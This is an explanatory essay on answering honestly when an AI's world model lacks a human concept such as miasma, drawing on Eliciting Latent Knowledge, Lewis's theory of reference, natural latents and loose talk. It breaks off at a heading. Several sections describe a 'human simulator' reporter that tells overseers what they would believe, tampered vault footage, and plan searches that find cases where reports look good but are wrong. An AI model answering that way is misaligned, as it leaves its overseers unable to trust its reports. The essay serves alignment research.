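# How an honest AI should answer when its world model only approximates, or partly lacks, a human concept

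## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI system may predict the world very well using categories that differ from the ones people use, but the people who rely on it still ask questions in their own words. Some of those words will fit the AI's categories badly, and others may match none of them, which makes it unclear what an honest reply would be. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Work on it also draws on older philosophy of science about what happens to a concept when a better theory replaces the one it came from.

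Suppose a health officer believes that illness comes from miasma, a poisonous vapour that rises from filth and rotting matter and has a recognisable smell. Many doctors believed this well into the nineteenth century. The officer visits a house where two children are ill and asks an AI, "Is there miasma in this house?" The AI predicts illness with a model of microbes, water, insects and drains. According to that model, the privy has leaked into the well, bacteria in the water are making the children ill, and the stink in the yard is unpleasant but more or less harmless.

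The AI could reply "yes", because the house does contain something that comes from filth and makes people ill. That reply reports on the *nearest counterpart* of miasma, whatever in the AI's model comes closest to playing the role of the human concept. The AI could also reply "yes, but the danger is in the well water, so opening the windows will not help". This adds a *flag*, a statement that the concept fits imperfectly and how. Or it could give a *no-referent answer*, saying that miasma does not exist and the question has no answer as asked. Some researchers hold a fourth view, that safety does not depend on questions like this one, so long as the AI honestly answers plainer ones, such as whether the children will recover.

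These replies differ in how they treat the *mismatch*, a difference between a concept and its nearest counterpart that can change an answer or a decision. Here it can change a decision, because an officer who hears only "yes" may air the bedrooms and do nothing about the well.

### Predictor and reporter

Researchers had worried about problems of this kind for about a decade before *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) put them in the form that most later work uses. The report, written for the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that runs the locks and sensors of a vault to protect a diamond. The AI uses a predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. But footage can look good because a thief has replaced the diamond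 with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor could hardly forecast such footage correctly unless it represented the tampering somewhere in its *AI world model*, the internal model an AI uses to predict what will happen.

To get at that information, the developers attach a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human language. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* converts what the AI's model contains into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that belief. The two give the same answers as long as people can see what is going on. Their answers differ when the AI's plan involves something that people cannot detect,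 which is when the developers most need the reporter.

Christiano and colleagues picture both the human's model and the AI's as Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The AI's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. Translating between them is then mechanical, since one can search the points for the diamond and check which region it lies in. The two models have different *ontologies*, the sets of things and properties they use to describe the world, but this doesn't make any question about the diamond hard to answer.

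Their report describes clean breaks in physical theory, such as a human who thinks in rigid bodies and an AI that thinks in atoms, as useful simplified examples that are not very likely in practice. The same caution applies to miasma. They worry far more about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal categories don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. The officer could grasp the idea of a microbe in an afternoon, but people may not be able to learn the categories of a large neural network that quickly, or at all. An answering policy that looks easy for miasma could therefore be much harder to carry out for such a network. Miasma is still a helpful example because we understand both miasma and microbes, and so can see how the two sets of concepts differ.

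### The two answers in symbols

Some notation makes the contrast between translation and simulation exact. The human's world model is W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible histories of the world, as the human conceives of them. P is a probability distribution over those histories. Ω is the set of possible observations, for instance everything an inspector might see and smell on a visit. O gives the observation that each history would produce. The AI's world model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both models share Ω because the human and the AI receive the same observations, but S′, P′ and O′ may differ from S, P and O.

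A further function, Answer, takes a question q and a probability distribution over S and returns an answer in ordinary language. It works only on the human's histories, since those are what the human's words describe. The human simulator, given an observation ω, computes

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Reading from the inside outwards: find the human histories that would have produced ω, weigh them by their probability, and answer the question from the result. (This is an idealised human, who makes no slips of reasoning.) The direct translator computes

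IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The inference now takes place in the AI's model. The *correspondence map* c, a function from S′ to S, turns each of the AI's histories into one of the human's, and Answer then applies to that human history.

Suppose the landlord scrubs the yard and burns herbs before the officer arrives. The officer smells nothing, and HumanAnswer is "no miasma". The human simulator in effect uses its own map between the two models, c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)), which gives what a human would infer from how the AI's history would look to an observer. A clean house and a perfumed one look and smell the same, so c\* treats them alike, whereas a good c distinguishes them, because the officer's own model can represent filth hidden under perfume. Training may still favour c\*, because specifying it requires only the human's model, while c has to connect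 two models and may be very complicated.

A missing concept causes difficulty even when no observation is deceptive. The AI's model distinguishes between histories that differ only in which bacteria live in the well. The officer's model has no variable for bacteria, so c has to map all of those histories to the same output, and it then looks like chance that one child falls ill and another does not. The officer can still think "something odd is making these children ill" without knowing what, and real human models have a good deal of this flexibility, but that thought is much less specific than what the AI started from. In general, when S has fewer distinctions than S′, c must discard information.

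It also matters which information c discards. Cut the AI's model down to two facts about a house, whether the yard stinks and whether the well carries disease, and let the officer's model record only whether miasma is present. Here are two candidates for c:

| House, in the AI's model | If c follows the smell | If c follows the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Stinking yard, contaminated well | Miasma | Miasma |
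| Stinking yard, clean well | Miasma | No miasma |
| Fresh yard, contaminated well | No miasma | Miasma |
| Fresh yard, clean well | No miasma | No miasma |

The two maps agree wherever stench and disease go together, and those are the houses that made the idea of miasma plausible. They disagree in the two middle rows. The formula for IntendedAnswer does not determine which map to use, because it takes c as given. It also assumes that each of the AI's histories has a corresponding human history. That assumption is harmless in the diamond example. But for a house where the smell is harmless and the water is not, the officer's theory may contain no history that fits, and c will still return one.

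### From reduction to elimination

Concepts can fit a new theory well, badly or hardly at all, and philosophers of science have studied these differences closely. Much of the modern discussion starts from Ernest Nagel's account of reduction, which he set out most fully in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains that, on Nagel's account, an old theory reduces to a new one when the old theory's laws follow logically from the new theory's laws together with bridge laws, which connect the two vocabularies.

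Temperature is the standard clean case. Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, go through the derivation. Treat a gas as a swarm of particles that obey Newton's laws and bounce off the walls of their container, and you get

PV = (2n/3) × (mv²/2),

where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the number of molecules and mv²/2 is the average kinetic energy of one of them. The older gas law says PV = μRT, with μ the amount of gas in moles, R a constant and T the temperature. Both 2n/3 and μR measure how much gas there is. What remains is average kinetic energy on one side and temperature on the other, and kinetic energy turns out to have the causal properties that the older theory ascribed to temperature. An AI that tracked only molecules could answer any question about how hot a gas is, and it would have nothing to flag.

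The philosopher Lawrence Sklar challenged even this case, arguing that different kinds of system realise temperature in different ways. That is a problem for a bridge law that equates temperature with one microscopic property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* reports the argument, along with replies from philosophers who think Nagel's account can accommodate it.

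Strict derivation is rarer than textbooks suggest. According to Galileo's law, bodies falling near the ground accelerate at a constant rate. According to Newton's theory, the rate changes slightly with distance from the centre of the earth. The two are inconsistent, so Newton's theory cannot entail Galileo's law, only something close to it. In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner revised the account to allow for this. In his version, the new theory entails a corrected form of the old one, which must strongly resemble the original and explain why the original worked as well as it did.

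Newtonian mass is an example of such a correction. At speeds far below that of light, experiments cannot distinguish the laws of special relativity from Newton's. But Newton treated mass as a property of a body, while relativity, as Churchland and Churchland read it, replaces that property with a relation between the body and a frame of reference. In that sense of the word, a body's mass is 1.00005 times its rest mass at a hundredth of the speed of light, and about 2.3 times at nine-tenths. Physicists today mostly reserve "mass" for the value at rest, so the old concept has two possible successors. In an *approximate reduction* like this one, the new theory recovers most of what people used the old concept to say, with corrections. A reporter could answer an engineer's question about the mass of a lorry without comment, but if asked about a particle in an accelerator, it would do better to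 say which quantity it meant.

Phlogiston is at the far end. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off this substance. In Lavoisier's theory, burning bodies take up oxygen instead. Nothing in the theory leaves them in the way phlogiston was supposed to, and chemists dropped the concept.

Several philosophers contributed to the idea that these cases lie on one range. *Post-Structuralist Angst* (Endicott 2001) credits Schaffner with extending his own account to a continuum in 1977. On this continuum, a strong analogy between the old theory and its corrected version justifies keeping the old ontology, and a weak one justifies replacing it. Paul Churchland and Clifford Hooker developed the idea further around 1980. Endicott's earlier *Collapse of the New Wave* quotes Churchland as writing that reduction "may be smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between".

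Miasma seems to be a case of *partial elimination*, in which some of what people took a concept to imply matches nothing in the new theory. A fair amount of what the officer believes is still true. Filth and disease do go together, draining swamps does reduce fevers, and some infections do travel through the air. But there is no single vapour that rises from rot, smells, and sickens those who breathe it. Bacteria in water, parasites that mosquitoes carry, and droplets from coughs now explain the illnesses once blamed on it.

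The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* distinguishes words that refer to nothing from words that refer to real things but are no use to a science. When scientists gave up demons as an explanation of strange behaviour, they concluded that the word "demon" had never referred to anything. Weeds exist, and a gardener can point to them, but the category cuts across the botanist's kinds and is no use in botany. "Miasma" is like "demon" when it names a vapour, but more like "weed" when it labels the sort of place where people fall ill. It is not obvious which meaning the officer intends on a given occasion, and the officer may not know either.

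Endicott objects that replacing a theory and reducing it are different things, and that putting both on a single scale blurs the difference. The scale is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody has supplied a unit for the strength of an analogy or a point below which a concept stops referring. The philosophical work gives reason to expect many intermediate cases, but it doesn't settle when an honest answer should change from "yes" to "there is no such thing".

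### Honesty and truthfulness

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition of honesty available for this setting. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables that show what an agent observes, what it decides and what it is trying to achieve. One diagram represents the world as it is, and another represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

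An answer is *truthful*, on their definition, if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. If the question is about Y, the answer y is truthful exactly when Y = y. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Writing e for what the agent observes and Pr_A for its own probabilities, y is honest exactly when

Pr_A(Y = y | e) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | e) for every possible value ŷ of Y.

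They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee gives it, the call is honest and untruthful. Another referee wrongly suspects that his linesmen take bribes, and overrules a correct report. He too is honest and wrong, this time because his model of the situation is bad. The gap closes as agents improve: Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information is truthful whenever it is honest. (Their impossibility theorem concerns something else, whether training on feedback can guarantee an honest agent.)

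All of this rests on the explicit assumption that the diagram of the world and the diagram of the agent's beliefs contain the same variables, and that every question names one of them. This assumption causes no problem for offside decisions. But if Y is "miasma in this house", with the values "yes" and "no", and the agent's model contains wells, bacteria and smells but no variable Y, then Pr_A(Y = yes | e) has no value. The inequality is therefore neither true nor false, and the definition classes neither "yes" nor "no" as honest or dishonest. Friedl and colleagues raise this problem among the limitations of their work. They ask what an honest answer would be when the variable maps to nothing in the agent's world model, and leave the question open.

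The definition also cannot rank the other replies to the officer against a bare "yes", because it cannot express them. In this framework an answer is always a single value of a variable, and neither "there is no such thing" nor "yes, but it is in the water" is a value of Y.

One repair is to spell the concept out in terms that the AI's model does contain, for example as "a vapour from rotting matter that causes illness when people breathe it". The AI would give that a probability close to zero, so the honest answer is "no", and an officer who hears "no" will probably conclude that the house is safe. Another repair is to pass the AI's beliefs through the correspondence map first and call an answer honest if it is the most probable one on the human side. This gives the right result for the diamond. But for the third house in the table, which has a fresh yard and a contaminated well, a reporter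 would honestly answer "no" if its map follows the smell and "yes" if its map follows the illness, even though its beliefs about the water are the same in both cases.

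## Answering with the nearest counterpart

For a house with a fresh yard and a contaminated well, mapping "miasma" to the smell gives the answer "no", while mapping it to the cause of illness gives "yes". But the reporter may not be free to choose between these mappings, because the officer's word already has a meaning. If that meaning picks out the contamination, then "yes, there is miasma" is the right answer, even though the officer is wrong about much else. The best-developed argument for this comes from a theory of how scientific words get their meaning.

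### Meaning as a role

David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, proposed that a theory defines its new words by giving each of them a role. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrated the idea with a detective who reconstructs a murder for a group of listeners. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and set a time bomb, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they can tell that X means whoever did the things X does in the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the listeners must conclude that X is Plum.

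In symbols, write the theory as T[t], where t stands for the new terms. Put a variable in their place and the result is T[x], a condition that things in the world may or may not satisfy. The definition is then

t = the x such that T[x].

The right-hand side contains only words that people already understood. The AI can therefore answer the officer's question by deduction. Miasma is, by the meaning of the word, whatever plays a certain role in causing illness. Contamination from the privy plays that role, according to the AI's model. So miasma is contamination from the privy. Lewis stressed that such identifications follow from the meaning of the old word together with the new theory, and that people do not adopt them for convenience.

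Contamination doesn't quite play the role, because bacteria in a well do not smell or float through the bedrooms. Lewis dealt with this kind of mismatch by imagining that the detective made one small mistake, saying Y went to the attic at 11:17 when Y went at 11:37. Strictly, the story is then true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that X does not exist. The names should refer to whoever fits the story best, as long as the fit is close enough and nobody else fits equally well. For everyday concepts, Lewis suggested building in this tolerance from the start. His method was to collect the platitudes, the beliefs about the thing that everyone shares, and require a candidate to satisfy most of them, without specifying which.

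Suppose the officer's platitudes about miasma are the five in this table.

| Platitude | Bacteria from the privy | Stench in the yard | Arsenic from a poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes from filth | Yes | Yes | No |
| It smells | No | Yes | No |
| It travels through the air | No | Yes | No |
| It sickens people who take it in | Yes | No | Yes |
| It makes people in one place ill together | Yes | No | Yes |

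"Most" means at least three. The bacteria qualify and the arsenic does not, which seems right. The stench also qualifies, which is awkward because it harms nobody. But some platitudes matter more than others. In *Naming the Colours* (1997), Lewis allowed that something could deserve the name of a colour without fitting everything people believe about colours, but he listed claims that no theory of colour may make, such as that colours vanish in the dark or that people cannot detect them. If, similarly, no theory of miasma may deny that it sickens people, the stench no longer qualifies and only the bacteria do.

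One good reason for this tolerance is that scientific theories, as Lewis remarked, are often nearly true of something but rarely exactly true of anything. If a word named nothing whenever its theory contained an error, most terms from past science, and probably many of today's, would name nothing. Allowing near fits also helps explain how people can keep communicating while a theory changes. Lewis considered the view that a term keeps the meaning it had when it was introduced, and pointed out that this view works only if the term can name something that fits the original theory imperfectly. The officer and the AI are in much the same position as an early and a later user of a term.

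This tolerance for imperfect fit has a limit. In Lewis's view, phlogiston theory isn't close to true of anything, so "phlogiston" names nothing. But he never claimed that the limit was sharp. In *Reduction of Mind*, he took it to be indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", the phlogiston chemists' name for oxygen, refers to oxygen or to nothing. In *Should a materialist believe in qualia?*, Lewis (1999) said that the question "how good is good enough?" has no settled answer and may be partly political. A materialist who wants to sound conservative can say that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, exist but aren't quite what people take them to be. An opponent who wants to make materialism sound outlandish can just as legitimately call the same things bogus. An AI asked about a borderline concept could therefore say either "yes" or "there is no such thing" without misusing the word.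 Lewis's theory supports the plain answer only for concepts that fit fairly well.

It also seems that nothing settles which platitudes belong to a term's definition and which are merely beliefs about the thing. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, called this the main puzzle about such definitions. If we add to the table a sixth platitude that the officer certainly holds, "airing a room removes it", the bacteria satisfy only three of the six, which is no longer most. The stench satisfies four but is harmless, so nothing now deserves the name, although no fact about the house has changed. Lewis accepted that people have no authoritative list of their platitudes, and thought the resulting indecision harmless within limits. That is plausible for colours, where the fit is close, but less convincing for miasma.

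### Ten guests and a poisoner

Christiano and colleagues give a different argument about miasma. In their version, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma. Ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for so many illnesses at once. They argue that the AI should say miasma was present, because something real does cause such outbreaks and the overseers' word should refer to it.

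In a variant of the story, a bioterrorist finds the guest list and poisons everyone on it. The same ten people fall ill, and the overseers would again infer miasma. This time the AI should not agree with them, because the poisoner has reproduced the usual pattern only "by coincidence".

The rule behind both halves seems to be that the AI should identify whatever normally produces the pattern from which people infer the concept, and answer "yes" when that thing produced the pattern this time. The pattern alone isn't enough. The poisoner case separates this policy from a human simulator, which would answer "miasma" both times because a person who saw only ten sick guests would.

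The same rule explains their chair example. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, in which nothing stays the same from one minute to the next, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. It should say yes, because people say "it's the same chair" to explain why the chair looks the same as before, and that explanation corresponds to something real. But if somebody has meanwhile swapped the chair for a carefully chosen copy, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that this is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. The copy looks the same because it was chosen to match.

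A virus may count as miasma when a poison may not, even though the overseers' theory mentions neither, because the overseers already have the concept of a poisoner. They could understand "somebody poisoned the guests" at once, and if they heard it, they would withdraw the word "miasma". A good correspondence map should send the poisoning to the human history in which someone poisons the guests. The overseers' model has no such history for the virus, and "miasma" is the closest concept they have.

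Christiano and colleagues do not put much weight on this example. They say that people's model of miasma is too thin to support unambiguous statements, and that working out what an AI should do about it would be a problem for philosophy, not machine learning. They offer the verdict as what they would intuitively want. It agrees with Lewis's approach, since both apply the word to whatever plays the role in ordinary cases, but neither shows that an AI's model will contain such a thing.

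### When a counterpart must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the information needed to recover one of the first agent's concepts, whatever the internal structure of that model. They call the agents Alice and Bob. Here, Alice is the human and Bob is the AI.

Each agent observes the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and explains them with a *latent*, a variable that the agent does not observe but infers. Alice's latent is Λ. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first is *mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other, so that

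P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The other condition is *redundancy*. Either observation is enough by itself to work out Λ, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is their standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed molecular states of two chunks some distance apart. You can work out the temperature very precisely from either chunk alone, which gives redundancy. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other, which gives mediation.

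Their first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. A mediator accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must contain all the information they share. A redundant variable can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of that shared information and must be recoverable from the mediator. An AI that tracks only molecules, and whose variables fully explain why the two chunks resemble each other, must therefore encode the temperature somewhere in those variables, even if no single part of the network stands for it.

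The second theorem is that only natural latents have this guarantee. Suppose that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, and she wants it to be a function of Bob's latent no matter which mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice must therefore be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

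Real concepts will meet these conditions only roughly, but the theorems still hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error as leftover entropy, the uncertainty about one variable that remains when you know another. It is zero bits if the second variable determines the first, and one bit if the first remains as uncertain as a fair coin toss. If at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable remain given either observation, and mediation fails by at most ε_med, then at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits remain given the mediator.

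One example is a biased coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

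The same analysis applies to the party, here with invented numbers. Suppose ten guests sit at two tables of five, and one party in ten exposes all its guests to something harmful. Each guest has a 90 per cent chance of falling ill if there was an exposure and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. Knowing whether one guest fell ill leaves about 0.15 bits of uncertainty about whether there was an exposure, while knowing this for everyone at a table leaves only about 0.004. "Something at the party made people ill" is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and any model that fully explains why the two tables fall ill together must contain it to within about 0.008 bits.

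For a concept of this kind, the theorem guarantees that a suitable correspondence map exists. But it doesn't provide a way to find that map inside a large network, or to train a reporter to use it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words go with which natural latents.

The guarantee also requires the two agents to give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂. The officer expects children in well-aired houses to stay healthier, and the AI expects no difference. This disagreement doesn't matter if X₁ and X₂ cover only who falls ill at parties and the two agree about that. But the guaranteed counterpart is only as specific as the chosen observations. If a poisoner would produce the same pattern of illness as a virus, "something at the party made people ill" covers both, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a counterpart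 that fits the virus alone. The second half of the miasma verdict needs further observations to which both agents give the same probabilities, such as whether the guests' families fall ill a few days later.

There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be computed with certainty from either. The heights of fathers and sons don't meet this condition, because they are related but neither is enough to determine the genes and upbringing behind the relation. A person's concept of a family's "natural height" might be useful, but a different model could explain the same heights with nothing that corresponds to it.

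### How far models' concepts match people's

Whether AI systems share human concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell think a large degree of convergence is the normal outcome. They point to babies who learn a word from a handful of examples, interpretable features inside neural networks, and 2024 work by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different networks arrive at similar internal representations.

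*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people more directly. The researchers digitised the results of three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories. People in those studies had judged how well each item fit its category, such as whether a robin is a good example of a bird. The researchers then took the numerical vectors that more than 40 language models use to represent these words, used a standard algorithm to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, and measured how well the groups matched those categories.

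The measure is 0 when groupings overlap only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. All the models did better than chance. They averaged about 0.45 for the vectors at the model's input and about 0.55 at whichever internal layer matched people best. Size didn't help much. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that was built to represent text rather than write it, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

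The match was much worse within categories. People regard robins as more typical birds than penguins, so Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for "robin" is closer to its vector for "bird" than its vector for "penguin" is. They compared people's typicality rankings with the rankings by closeness, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. At the input layer, BERT scored 0.38 and most of the text-writing models scored below 0.15. The layers that best separated the categories scored even lower. So the models tended to group things as people do, but matched people poorly on which members of a group are typical.

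These results are moderately encouraging for a policy of plain answers in typical cases, and less so in odd ones. The evidence is indirect, because the distance between two vectors is only one way a network could store what it has learned about birds, and a model with a low correlation might still rank birds correctly if asked. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not include closed frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and the largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters. More importantly, these models learned from human writing, and the test used familiar human categories. A system trained to predict bacteria, prices or the weather from raw measurements is much less likely to develop categories like ours, so the messy mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues would be most likely in such systems.

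### Failure in unusual cases

A counterpart can fit every ordinary case and still be badly wrong in a rare one, and an average measure of fit will hardly show it. In the coin example, the average is only 0.058 bits, and nearly all of it comes from the roughly 6 per cent of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For the coins nearest to fair, you can learn almost nothing about the second batch from the first. A correspondence map could likewise be excellent on average but useless for a small class of situations that includes the dangerous ones.

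Lewis would reply that ordinary concepts already allow for this, because a definition in terms of a role mentions what *typically* happens. He describes a green-covered book that looks green at noon, at sunset and under fluorescent light. Under a sodium lamp it may look some other colour, and we say that the lamp causes an illusion, not that the book has no colour. Normal conditions are the ones people mostly meet, in his words "actually, nowadays, and hereabouts".

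That works well as long as the world stays within the range. But an AI that searches through thousands of plans for one that gets a good report isn't considering a typical sample of situations. If its counterpart to "the children are healthy" fails in one strange situation out of a million, a strong enough search may find that situation, because the report looks good there and the plan may be easy to carry out.

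A more promising reply, from Christiano and colleagues, is to ask about an object's history when its classification is in doubt. Suppose an AI is told to produce a strawberry on a plate. It may be unclear whether an arrangement of atoms that the AI built from nothing counts as a strawberry. It is much clearer whether the thing on the plate came off a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and whether the seed came from another plant, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the strawberry directly, the chain breaks at the first step, and the honest answer to "why is this a strawberry?" might be that something happened which the questioner can't understand. The reporter doesn't need a perfect boundary for "strawberry" as long as it can tell the normal history from the others.

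The history test also has an acknowledged gap, because it catches only departures from a history that people already have in mind. If Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, people assume that he learned it somewhere. If a tiny machine in his brain had supplied the word, it would be plainly false to say that he learned it. But if Bob picks the number 7 when asked for a random number, people have no particular explanation in mind, so the AI may attribute his choice to chance even if tiny machines nudged his neurons. How much the test protects people therefore depends on how much they already understand about how things normally happen.

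### Loose talk and who knows it is loose

Even in ordinary cases, "yes, there is miasma" may seem a bit of a fudge, but people fudge all the time. In *Pragmatic Halos*, Lasersohn (1999) gives the example of someone who says that Mary arrived at three o'clock when she arrived fifteen seconds later. He holds that this is strictly false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. In his account, the exact meaning of an expression has a "halo" of other things that differ from it only in ways the speakers can ignore, such as the moments just before and after three. Words like "exactly" shrink the halo.

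On his account, a statement is close enough if its looseness doesn't hide a distinction that matters, and the size of the error can be a poor guide to whether it does. Suppose some attackers are waiting for a town to fall asleep. "The townspeople are asleep" is close enough if a few insomniacs are up at home, but not if the same number of people are awake and standing guard. In a sleep laboratory where one wakeful subject would ruin the experiment, "the subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions.

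By this standard, "yes" is a poor answer to the officer. It hides the difference between air and water, which matters because the officer is about to open the windows. The officer also doesn't know that the answer is approximate. When someone says "three o'clock", both people know roughly how imprecise it might be. But the officer takes "miasma" literally, and only the AI can tell how far that is from the truth.

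A follower of Lewis could object that "yes" is strictly true rather than loose, because "miasma" refers to the contamination. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* describes a similar move for times of day, on which "9 o'clock" has a second meaning that covers everything from 8:55 to 9:05. Lauer, in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, follows Lasersohn in rejecting that idea, and tests whether a speaker can state the exception without sounding contradictory. "Homer is bald, he has, like, three hairs left" sounds fine, so "bald" can be literally true of a man with a few hairs. But saying that Mary was here by three and that she turned up slightly later sounds like a contradiction, so the first claim must be strictly false if she was even a little late. "There is miasma here, but it's in the water and you can't smell it" would probably strike the officer as a contradiction and an epidemiologist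 as a mild joke. Even if Lewis is right about reference and "yes" is true, it can leave the officer with a false belief about what to do, and the officer will still open the windows.

Defenders of the plain answer have two fairly good replies. First, the reporter can use Lasersohn's standard to decide when a plain answer is close enough. If the officer only has to decide whether to move the children out of the house, the difference between air and water doesn't matter, and the reporter can say "yes". Second, the officer can ask more questions, and the reporter can answer them in the same vocabulary. If the officer asks whether opening the windows will drive the miasma out, the reporter can say "no". If the officer asks whether the children will recover if they stop drinking from the well, the reporter can say "probably". A few such answers could correct the officer's mistake without a lecture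 on bacteria. Needless precision can also mislead. Lauer notes that when a speaker is more exact than listeners expect, they look for a reason and may draw conclusions the speaker never intended.

Both replies assume that the reporter knows what the answer is for, or that the officer will think of the right follow-up question. Lauer gives an example in which the first assumption fails. Someone planning the coffee for a council meeting asks how many people will come and is told "thirty", which is close enough for coffee. When the planner replies, "Oh, great, then we'll have a quorum", the person who answered has to explain that only 27 are coming. Lauer argues that an assertion commits the speaker to its literal content, even when everyone expected some looseness, and that the speaker must take it back once the exact truth matters. This is easy in conversation. But if the officer writes "miasma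 present" in a ledger, and a year later a sanitary board reads it and orders bigger windows for the whole street, the AI may have no chance to take back its answer.

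## Answering and stating the mismatch

If the AI had mentioned the well when the officer first asked, the ledger would not have misled anyone a year later. Christiano considered this kind of reply shortly before the report on the diamond vault. In his example, someone asks whether Alice is sick. Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will not make her ill. Only the AI's model includes the bacteria, so the correspondence map has to round her condition to "sick" or "not sick", and it isn't clear which. Christiano thought it would be better for the AI to describe the nuance, even if it could not explain its whole model.

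He also doubted that safety requires this, mainly because he thinks events that people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people can understand. Still, describing the nuance felt to him like the right behaviour, so he was hesitant about training an AI to round and wondered whether a quite different approach might work.

A reporter that rounds computes Answer(q, c(·)) and passes on the result, so the listener learns nothing about c. A flag that describes the mismatch is partly a statement about c, for instance that it merged two cases or involved an arbitrary choice. Answer cannot produce such a flag, however good the map is, because it takes only human histories as input. To get flags, developers would have to train the reporter to do more than compute Answer.

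The best reason to take that trouble is that honest reporters with different maps can give opposite answers about the house with a fresh yard and a contaminated well. Both believe the same things about the water and the air, so either could say instead, "Filth has got into the well and is making people ill, but there is nothing harmful in the air." Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty also applies again, since this reply is about things the AI's model does contain. The officer can then decide whether to call it miasma.

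### Four kinds of flag

The original house has a stinking yard and a contaminated well. The easiest way to flag the mismatch is a *standing notice*, which the AI attaches to every answer about miasma: "This system does not predict illness in terms of miasma, so treat the answer as approximate." The notice is accurate, but it applies equally to every house in the town, so the officer learns nothing about this one from it. At best, it prompts the officer to ask another question, if the officer still reads it.

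The AI could instead *flag the mismatch only where it changes the answer* the officer needs. If the officer is deciding whether to move the children out, the AI says "yes". If the officer mentions the windows, it says "yes, but it's in the well water, so opening them won't help". A tactful doctor would probably do much the same. But the AI has to know or guess what the officer will do, and it can't guess what a sanitary board will do next year.

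In a *counterpart statement*, the AI avoids the guessing by saying which counterpart it used and where that differs from the concept: "By 'miasma' I mean the contamination from the privy. As you would expect, it comes from filth and makes people ill. But it is in the water, it has no smell, and fresh air does not remove it." This answer is longer, and some of it may be irrelevant to the officer's decision, but a stranger who finds it in a ledger can still understand it.

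Finally, the AI could teach the officer *a new word*. It could explain that living things too small to see can get into water and multiply inside the people who drink it, and suggest calling them germs. The officer could then ask whether there are germs in the well, in the milk or on the nurse's hands, and the AI could answer plainly. Teaching a word takes the most effort at the start but saves effort later. Unlike the other flags, it also gives the officer's own model a variable it lacked.

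### When the candidates disagree

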